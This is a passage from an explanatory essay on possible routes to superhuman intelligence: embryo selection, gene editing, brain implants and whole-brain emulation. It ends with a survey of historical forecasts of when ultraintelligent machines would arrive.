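Nobody has yet compared the predictions with the results. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) notes that most of the data on polygenic screening come from modelling. The oldest known children chosen this way are a little over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, so their adult IQs will remain unknown for years. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) tested polygenic scores on real embryos, but for breast cancer risk rather than intelligence, and the differences between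 embryos were usually modest.

Even if Nucleus is right, 7 IQ points would lift an average child above about 68 per cent of people, whereas Good's definition requires someone who far surpasses all of them.

### Many generations in a dish

Selection would be far more powerful if scientists could repeat it without waiting for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, they would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes a theoretical gain in intelligence of several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a child takes to mature.

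If every round added as much as Shulman and Bostrom's single round with perfect prediction, ten rounds would add 115 points. With Nucleus's accuracy, they would add 71. Ten six-month rounds would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary human generations.

The real gains would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The score would also become less accurate, because it relies partly on markers that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with the variants that matter. Each generation reshuffles the DNA, which separates some markers from those variants.

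Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, but thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, went further in *New Paper* (2013). It suggested that repeated selection might be the only way of amplifying intelligence, apart from emulating brains on computers, that would have a large enough effect to change the odds of getting safe AI before dangerous AI. The institute could not tell whether the odds would get better or worse, since cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

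The laboratory methods do not exist yet. Japanese researchers made working mouse eggs from stem cells in 2016, but human cells have proved harder. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donor eggs, made the eggs discard some of the chromosomes, and fertilised them. Only about 9 per cent developed for about six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would have to get this step right many times in a row, and a child would be the first real test of whether it had. Gwern puts the method more than ten years away and guesses that it would cost $1 million to $100 million. But he also mentions human cloning, which people expected long ago and, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

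### Editing genes

Gene editing changes the DNA directly instead of choosing among the combinations that chance provides. Gwern's notes on *embryo editing* point out that its gains rise in proportion to the number of edits. By contrast, doubling the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would take more than 500 embryos.

But each edit has a very small effect. Suppose 10,000 variants contribute equally to the genetic half of the variance in IQ, and the better version of each is as common as the worse one. Each variant then contributes a variance of 112.5/10,000, so changing one copy to the better version raises IQ by 0.15 points. Matching the 11.5 points from perfect selection among ten embryos would take about 77 such changes.

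Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. A score can use a marker that has no effect itself, because choosing an embryo means choosing the whole stretch of DNA around the marker, including the variant that has the effect. Editing the marker alone would achieve nothing. Researchers have identified many regions of DNA associated with intelligence, but in most of them they do not know which variant is responsible.

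The risks also grow with the number of edits. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the DNA, an embryo would have a 46 per cent chance of getting through 77 edits unharmed. With the 667 edits needed for 100 IQ points, the chance would be about one in 800.

An edit can also have unwanted effects when it works as planned. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes the "Doogie mice", which had extra copies of a gene involved in learning. They learned better than other mice but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines someone who makes the same change and then alters another gene to reduce the pain, but he concedes that the complications would soon multiply.

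Gene editing has had successes in medicine. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for him alone, which corrected a single wrong letter in a gene for a liver enzyme. The liver readily absorbs the fatty particles that carried the editor. An adult brain is much harder to reach. Its roughly 86 billion neurons have also already grown and formed connections, so changing genes that guide early development might come too late.

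Editing an embryo avoids this problem, but any mistake can pass to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls, in 2018. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, but the changes were not exactly the ones he intended, and some cells seem not to have been edited at all. At least two American companies said in 2025 that they would research embryo editing to prevent disease.

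Pearce thinks changes passed from parents to children would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years to produce a superintelligence. He puts more hope in adults who edit their own genes to become cleverer, then use that added intelligence to design the next edit. This is Good's loop with people in place of machines. Pearce admits that proper trials would take decades and expects enthusiasts to go ahead without them. But skipping the trials would not make the loop much faster, because people would still have to wait to find out whether an edit had made them cleverer or harmed them.

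### An IQ of 1,600

The assumptions behind the estimate of 0.15 of a point per edit lead to the strange result that editing could give an average person an IQ of 1,600. An average person has two copies of each of the 10,000 variants, and about half of those 20,000 copies are the worse version. Changing all the worse copies would add 1,500 points. Steve Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an embryo-screening company, used similar reasoning in 2014 to suggest that IQs of around 1,000 might be possible.

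Ten perfect rounds of embryo selection would give an average person an IQ of 215, which no test could measure, because scores only rank people against one another. Test makers try their questions on a few thousand people, and a sample of that size includes hardly anyone to compare with a person above 160. If the normal curve continued indefinitely, an IQ of 215 would occur once in about 110 trillion people, roughly a thousand times as many as have ever lived.

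Minds far beyond the present human range may still be possible. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a type of chicken that breeders had left unchanged since 1957 alongside a 2005 commercial type, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the old type averaged 0.9 kilograms and the new one 4.2. Breeders had gone far beyond the original range by accumulating many small genetic effects, as iterated selection would. But fast-growing chickens are also prone to lameness and heart trouble, and nobody knows what the equivalent problems would be in a brain.

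A predicted IQ of 215 does not show whether a person would far surpass everyone now alive, as Good required, or would be only a little better than today's best mathematicians and no better than today's best novelists.

### Objections and replies

The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus a "new eugenics" company, according to Wikipedia's *Nucleus Genomics*. The company's founder, Kian Sadeghi, replied that the service is not eugenics because it gives people information they can use for their child. Offering parents a test is obviously different from sterilising people by force, but Muller's proposal was voluntary too, and he still called it a way to direct human evolution. If most wealthy families selected for intelligence, others might feel they had to do the same. City News Service puts the price of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at 50,000 to 200,000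 dollars, which is more than most families could afford.

Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, object that screening undermines parental trust, stigmatises disability and narrows genetic diversity. I find the diversity objection weak when couples choose among their own embryos, because the choice only very slightly changes how common each of thousands of variants is. The objection about trust is more serious, because the scores are so inaccurate that many parents who pay for a cleverer child will have an ordinary one, and they may be disappointed in that child.

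Some people accept genetic treatment for disease but not genetic enhancement. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* argues that there is no natural boundary between the two. A neurological disease might lower someone's cognitive ability from two standard deviations above average to one. That person would still be above average while ill, and a cure would restore an exceptional ability. This is a good argument against defining illness by a cut-off on a test, but a line can be somewhat arbitrary and still be worth drawing, as speed limits are.

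Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026) argues that many of the apparent genetic effects behind embryo scores come from the social and economic circumstances that genetically similar people tend to share. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they grow up in the same family. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, but they were all of European ancestry, and scores usually work less well for people of other ancestries. The article also objects that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that little compels companies to say which studies they rely on.

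In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening for disease was not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025). It did not assess selection for intelligence, which it considers outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

### Implants

A brain implant could help someone who is already an adult, so nobody would have to wait a generation. So far, implants have mostly restored abilities that people had lost. Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech almost impossible to understand. A computer turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, with up to 97.5 per cent accuracy, at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In 2025, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per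 cent accuracy.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The company said twelve people had its implants in September 2025, and its trials had 21 participants by January 2026. These devices can greatly help a person who cannot move, but a healthy person would need brain surgery to control a cursor slightly more slowly than with a mouse.

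More electrodes may not help healthy people much. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits a second in tasks such as typing, playing video games and memorising cards, although their senses take in about a billion. They conclude that an implant would face the same limit as the hand or the voice. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) reply that the estimate leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, which involves far more information. They are probably right about the brain as a whole, but solving harder problems requires better deliberate thinking, which seems to be the slow part.

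To be worthwhile for healthy users, an implant would therefore have to improve thinking itself by enough to justify the risks of bleeding and infection, and keep working for decades. The closest result so far is in memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded the brain activity of epilepsy patients while they successfully memorised images, then stimulated the same region with patterns based on those recordings. The patients' short-term memory improved by about 35 per cent. Many of them already had memory problems, however, and remembering a third more images would still leave a healthy person far short of Good's standard.

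A future implant might instead connect a person to a computer that did most of the thinking. If almost anyone could take that person's place, the computer would be the ultraintelligent part, and the implant would serve only as an interface to it.

The geniuses Good described breeding would at least do their own thinking. But a child conceived in 2027 is unlikely to do original research before about 2050. Such children will matter to the creation of an ultraintelligent machine only if governments hold AI back until then, as some writers have proposed, or if machines reach a ceiling and stay below it for decades.

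## Whole-brain emulation as a route to ultraintelligence

Breeding and implants start from a living brain and try to improve it. Whole-brain emulation would instead scan a particular brain and run its causal organisation on a computer, closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In 1965, Good estimated the cost of something similar. He thought a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

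Good's figures imply ten billion neurons. The modern count is about 86 billion, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. At his price of ten dollars a neuron, that many would cost 860 billion dollars, more than the output of the American economy in 1965. The thousandth of a Keynes that he expected people to provide, worth about 280 million dollars at the time, would have bought 28 million neurons, fewer than half as many as a mouse has.

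Neurons can do nothing without their connections, which would be harder to reproduce. The human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 16 billion neurons and an estimated 164 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The ten dollars for each neuron would therefore also have to cover about 10,000 synapses.

### Good's machine and a copied brain

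Good proposed a network that people would teach like a child, not a copy of a particular person. He wrote that to build it, people would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both.

An emulation would start with an adult's memories and skills, if the scan captured them. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that its builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but little understanding of how the whole brain produces intelligence. Similarly, someone who knows no Russian can copy a page of it accurately enough for a Russian to read.

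Zanichelli and colleagues keep the word "emulation" for a program that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They call a language model trained on somebody's diary a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

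### From a brain to a program

If possible, researchers would first record the living brain's activity so they could later compare the program with it. After death, they would fix the tissue with chemicals and cut it into slices 50 nanometres thick. A human brain about 93 millimetres high would make nearly 1.9 million slices.

They would then photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope, because the thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the pictures of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods might reduce that by a factor of 128.

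Next, software follows each fibre from slice to slice. It sometimes joins two separate fibres or breaks one in half, and people have to correct these errors. In 2018, reconstructing a fruit-fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work on average. A later project reduced the time for corrections to 19 minutes a neuron. Even at that speed, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 14 million years of full-time work, so mapping one depends on software that hardly ever needs correcting.

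The finished wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. Modellers usually estimate the strength from the number of synapses. They use the chemical a neuron releases to infer whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

The simplest common model of a neuron that fires is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model. If V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level and I is the input from other neurons, then

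τ dV/dt = −V + I

where τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. Suppose each incoming pulse adds 3 millivolts, half of the voltage leaks away every 10 milliseconds, and the threshold is 7 millivolts. Three simultaneous pulses add 9 millivolts and make the neuron fire. Pulses that arrive 10 milliseconds apart raise the voltage to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and never above 6, so the neuron stays silent however long they continue.

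Finally, the program needs a body, real or simulated, that feeds signals to the sensory neurons and responds to the motor neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a convincing virtual world for all the senses would need several hundred trillion operations per second, far less than emulating the brain itself.

### How much detail?

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a program could represent a brain. For eight of them they estimated both the memory and the processing speed that a human brain would need to run in real time:

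| Level | What the program tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in small sections of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
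| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Positions of the complexes within the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The processing figure for level 4 is even ten times lower than the inputs listed beside it would give.

The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where most participants guessed that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much processing as level 4, so these guesses barely narrowed down how large a computer would be needed.

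An emulation can model the brain at a level above individual molecules only if the details below that level do not matter much. A program that emulates an old computer has to reproduce its bits but can ignore the exact currents in its transistors, because small differences in current do not change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, tiny movements keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the computer, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no level below which the details can be ignored.

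Hardware has since become fast enough for level 4. A billion dollars would have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2008 on the roadmap's faster trend, and in 2023 on its slower one. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022 and cost about 600 million dollars, so the slower trend was close.

Zanichelli and colleagues now regard memory and the speed of moving data between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One leading chip can do the calculations fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to eight of them. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, a small fraction of those in a large AI data centre. If simple neurons are good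 enough, knowing what data to put in the memory is a greater difficulty than the hardware.

### The worm

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | All, in several individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and the brain and nerve cord of a male |
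| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly corrected |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully corrected |

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. The worm *C. elegans* was the obvious candidate because its wiring diagram had been available since 1986. But nobody has yet reproduced its full behaviour, which includes learning and sleep as well as crawling.

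One reason is that signals in the worm do not travel only through the wiring between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its makers adjusted the connections until the pattern of activity resembled recordings from real worms, then put the network in a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moved towards food in a realistic zigzag. This was a real test against behaviour, but it covered only one behaviour. The model also includes far fewer than the 90 per cent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call something a whole brain.

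Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 real worms to predict their neurons' activity. The networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. The results suggest that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### The fly

The best-tested model of a complete brain is a simulation of the adult fruit fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, with the connections taken from a real fly. Shiu's team adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

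The team then used the model to predict what other neurons would do. They compared the predictions with recordings of neural activity and with the effects of switching particular neurons on or off in living flies. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right. This is strong evidence that the wiring contains much of what is needed to explain these two behaviours, because a single adjustable number could not have produced so many correct predictions by itself.

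But feeding and grooming are simple responses, and the model leaves out a great deal. Its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. The model also has no direct electrical connections between neurons and almost none of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state, such as when it gets hungry.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation "that produces multiple behaviors". Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon and a co-author of the 2025 report, so neither the company's claims nor the report is an independent assessment of his model.

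Eon's video shows a fly that walks, cleans itself and feeds. According to digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the program reads only a few of the brain's output neurons to control the body. Two control turning, another sets the forward speed, and another extends the proboscis. The brain map does not include the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs, so other software had to coordinate the legs. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had published the code for the brain but not for its link to the body.

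The link matters because it can account for most of the body's movement. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) reports that he and three colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the virtual body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot explain how a fly walks. The experiment shows that lifelike walking does not prove that a brain has been emulated, though it is not evidence that Eon's link works in the same way.

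Amateurs produced many similar demonstrations after the release of the wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. One video shows a virtual fly playing the music game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that its maker trained the fly on a single track, and that the fly could not play others and made little use of what it saw. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not complete the loop from sensation to movement.

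### The mouse

In 2025, a consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse was alive, so they could compare it with the wiring.

Researchers tuned an earlier model of mouse visual cortex, from 2020, by adjusting its connections until its firing rates in response to moving stripes agreed with recordings from real mice. A later study measured the electrical currents in each layer of the cortex and found that the model got these wrong, so the researchers had to change the connections again. A model with so many adjustable numbers can match one set of measurements for the wrong reasons.

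The estimated cost of a complete map of a mouse brain has fallen sharply. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of 200 to 300 million dollars for the images, plus 7 to 21 billion for human corrections, and up to 17 years. It suggests that the map could now be made for about 100 million dollars in five years. The savings would come from swelling the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the connections, labelling neurons with coloured protein "barcodes", and using AI to trace them.

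Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. If they work, and the cost rises in proportion to volume, mapping a human brain would cost around 240 billion dollars. Good's hundred billion was of a similar magnitude, though he was pricing the artificial neurons rather than the map. Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years, but under this optimistic estimate the mapping alone would take longer.

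### Speed and copies

If emulation worked, a faithful copy of an average person would have average ability, and a copy of the world's best mathematician would be no better at mathematics than the original. Neither copy would meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass every human being.

A copy of the mathematician could still be an intelligence-amplifier in Ashby's sense, since it could choose proofs that the engineers who built it could not. The extra selection would come from evolution and the mathematician's education, whose results the engineers could copy without understanding them.

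An emulation could also run faster than the original brain. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through about 2.7 years every day. Running a level 4 emulation at that speed would take about 10²¹ operations per second, a thousand times the real-time figure. To the emulation, a colleague's ten-second reply would seem to take almost three hours, and an eight-hour laboratory experiment would seem to take eleven months.

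Speed would help most with work that mainly needs patience, such as reading everything ever written about a disease. If some problems are beyond any human mind, running an emulation faster would not solve them. Nobody knows whether a human mind could stay sane and curious for a thousand years. The emulation's owner could restore an earlier, fresher version, but it would lack everything learned since.

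Once the first emulation existed, each copy would need only more hardware. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could study a subject for ten subjective years in less than four days, and its owner could then make a thousand copies of the new expert. But the copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so for new ideas it would usually be better to emulate a thousand different experts.

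By Ashby's measure, numbers and speed achieve little on their own. A million emulations at 1,000 times human speed could try a billion times as many ideas as one person. If they only guessed, that would amount to about 30 bits of selection, while his problem with 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers needs about 6,644. The emulations would do far better if they learned from each failure, as researchers do, but then their success would depend on the quality of their judgement.

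I think the best case for ultraintelligence without any improvement to the minds is a very large group of emulations of the best people in every field. Good might have counted such a group as one machine if its computers were closely linked. The group could solve problems that would take human specialists centuries, and write a million drafts of a novel and keep the best. It is much less certain that the best draft would far surpass the greatest human novel, because the writers and judges would have only human talent and taste.

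### Editing an emulation

A better scan would not make an emulation cleverer than the original brain, so engineers who wanted a cleverer one would have to change the copy. They could add neurons, alter how quickly synapses change during learning, or connect the emulated brain directly to a calculator or a library.

Emulation would also allow experiments that are impossible with living people. An engineer could make a thousand copies of an emulation, change each one differently, give them all the same test and keep the best. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-hour test would take about 11 seconds. Ten years of original research would take about four days, whereas the parents of a selected embryo have to wait decades to see the result.

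How much this would achieve depends on how often a change does harm. Suppose the effects of random changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 IQ point. If the average effect is zero, the best of a thousand copies will gain about 3.2 points, and thirty such rounds would add almost 100 if the gains did not shrink. If the average change lowers IQ by 2 points, the best copy will gain only 1.2. If it lowers IQ by 4, even the best copy will usually be worse than the original. Evolution has been adjusting the brain for a very long time, so most random changes probably do some harm.

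This procedure is Ashby's amplifier applied to a person, since chance supplies the variations and a test selects among them. It is also a form of Engelbart's bootstrapping, but without the weakness that Hanson's example exposed, because the brains would improve along with the tools. An emulated neuroscientist who became a little cleverer could help choose the next change to her own mind, so making a person more capable and designing a better machine would be the same task.

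But the engineers would need much more understanding than copying required. Without it, they would depend on trial and error and face the problem Ashby met when he removed the glass fibre. A change that raises test scores might damage something the test doesn't measure, such as patience or honesty. If emulations are conscious, which Sandberg and Bostrom leave open, every failed experiment might also injure a person, and switching off the 999 rejected copies might amount to killing them.

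### The missing molecules

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, and it cannot show most of the receptors and ion channels that determine how a neuron responds. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm includes them. Swelling the tissue lets researchers label about twenty kinds of protein in the same sample, but they have not done this across a whole mammalian brain.

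The fly model's success with a single synaptic strength is encouraging, but a fly extends its proboscis towards sugar without having to learn to. A mathematician's knowledge probably depends on differences in strength between individual synapses, and a model that gave every synapse the same strength would lose that knowledge.

This would be a disaster for somebody who hoped to survive as an emulation, but less so for somebody who wanted an ultraintelligent machine. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of an individual from a "species generic" one, which has normal human behaviour and learning ability but no particular person's memories. A generic emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could get twenty years of education in about a week. The engineers would still have to get the rules of learning right, and those also depend on molecules that the microscope does not show.

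### How would anyone know that it worked?

The scan destroys the brain, so nobody could compare the emulation with the original afterwards. Even two perfect copies would soon behave differently, because small random events in a brain can lead to different thoughts. At most, one could ask that the emulation behave as the person might have.

Questioning by friends would be a weak test of whether an emulation matched the person they knew, because a language model trained on the person's letters might also pass. The fly experiments are more convincing because the researchers interfered with particular neurons and checked that the animal and the model changed in the same way. Nobody could ethically do this throughout a human brain. It is hard even in a mouse, where light microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres.

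Validation matters less if the aim is only ultraintelligence. Someone who claims to have emulated a particular person has to show that the program resembles that person, but a machine's work could show that it far surpassed every human, whether or not it resembled anyone. The lack of good tests would matter more if the emulation failed. It might produce nothing but seizures or confused speech, and the engineers would have to find out which of its trillions of synapses were wrong.

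### Artificial intelligence may get there first

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that partial results from brain research could be used in artificial intelligence, and that artificial intelligence might overtake emulation. A researcher who discovered how a mouse's cortex learns from a few examples could put the method into an ordinary AI program without copying a brain. Such a program would be closer to what Good had in mind than an emulation would.

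Engineers built the leading AI systems of 2026 without a map of any mammal's brain, although they took the general idea of an artificial neural network from biology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on whole-brain emulation.

Some researchers turned to emulation because they hoped AI based on human brains would share human values. One of them, writing in Asimov Press, began for this reason but is now less certain of it, given how fast AI has developed.

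AI could bring emulation closer, since it already traces neurons far more accurately than earlier software did. To close the remaining gaps, it would also have to work out what the missing molecules do and how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, problems that neuroscientists have not solved. An AI system that could do this might itself be close to ultraintelligence, and people would then have little need of an emulation to reach it.

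## Forecasts of when ultraintelligence would arrive

Researchers have been predicting when machines will outthink people since the late 1950s, and nearly all of the early dates have passed. Current forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

### Licklider and the Air Force estimate

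Licklider took his date for the end of the partnership between people and computers from a study group on the Air Force's future research problems. The group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. In 1960, Licklider reasoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it. He added that the 15 years might be 10 or 500, which would put the end between 1975 and 2465.

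The group's date was too early, even though it concerned a far more modest machine than Good's. Licklider's own range is so wide that it can hardly be wrong, but this also makes it little use for planning. His evidence of fast progress included the General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle any clearly stated problem. It solved small puzzles but not large ones, because the number of possible steps grew too quickly. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) considers the progress that impressed Licklider misleading in hindsight.

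### Good's four dates

In a 1959 lecture, Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming it would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions to their original sources, lists Good's later forecasts. In 1962 Good gave the date as 1978, in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000, and by 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

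In 1962 Good explained his estimate of the machine's cost but not his estimate of when it would arrive. He put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. He chose such a high figure because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He then suspected that he had overestimated, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as neurons. If one component could do the work of a million neurons by handling them one after another, 10,000 components could keep up with the whole cortex.

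Fast components came later than Good expected. In 1965 he was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors passed a billion only in 2000. But no ultraintelligent machine appeared then, so misjudging the speed of components was not his main error.

Good's main error was to infer intelligence from the number and speed of the parts. A neuron count gives a rough idea of how large a network has to be, but not of how to set its connections. Good expected reinforcement to set them, as in a child, and did not estimate how much calculation that would take. By outside estimates, GPT-4, a language model released in 2023 that was far from ultraintelligent, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The Cray-1 could do at most 160 million operations a second, so the same training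 would have taken it about four billion years.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) used the history of computers as a guide for his forecast. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived. He now thought an ultraintelligent machine was 24 years away, up from his 1962 estimate of 16 years.

### What Good's contemporaries expected

Good was not unusually optimistic for his time. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who died in 2016, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Simon may not have meant machines that could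 match people in every way.

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

Shannon was more cautious. In 1963 he said that, judging by the machines of the time, machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns might require a new kind of computer in which no single component has a simple job of its own, a description that fits modern neural networks fairly well. He added that people might find such a machine very difficult to invent.

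A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said later. The last group was right, since no such machine existed by 2022. The survey contradicts the usual story that everybody in the field expected success within a few years.

### Vinge's window

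Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known forecast in the generation after Good. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. This was a lower standard than Good's, because a machine can be more intelligent than people without far surpassing them. In the abstract of another version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the means to create such intelligence would exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023.

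Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers' power was already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, in which case computers could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge thought that if the second minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work.

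Processor clock speeds leveled off from about 2004, but chips kept improving because designers put more processors on each one. The hardware part of Vinge's forecast has therefore held up better than Good's. Vinge also expected the software to arrive after the hardware because it would take many false starts. His forecast period runs until the end of 2030.

He made a separate case for intelligence amplification in the sense of augmentation, in which he included computer networks and implants as well as better interfaces. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, he argued, so building on a working mind should be easier than learning how one works and then making another. He claimed that somebody with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence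 test, and he recommended trying teams of people and computers in chess tournaments.

Yudkowsky argued the opposite in 2008, using the analogy that it is easier to build a jumbo jet from scratch than to enlarge a bird to that size, even though the bird already flies. So far, machines have improved much faster than the people who work with them, in chess and elsewhere, which supports his view.

### Dates for emulation hardware

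Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave dates for hardware, not for a working emulation. On the faster of its two price trends, in 2019 a million dollars would buy a computer able to run a human brain in real time, if tracking each neuron's firing is enough. The date is 2033 if the program must also track voltages within each cell, and 2044 if it must track small molecules too.

The 2019 date was wrong. Frontier reached that speed three years later, at about 600 times the price. The error has mattered little because speed was not the main obstacle.

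| Forecast | Event | Date | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
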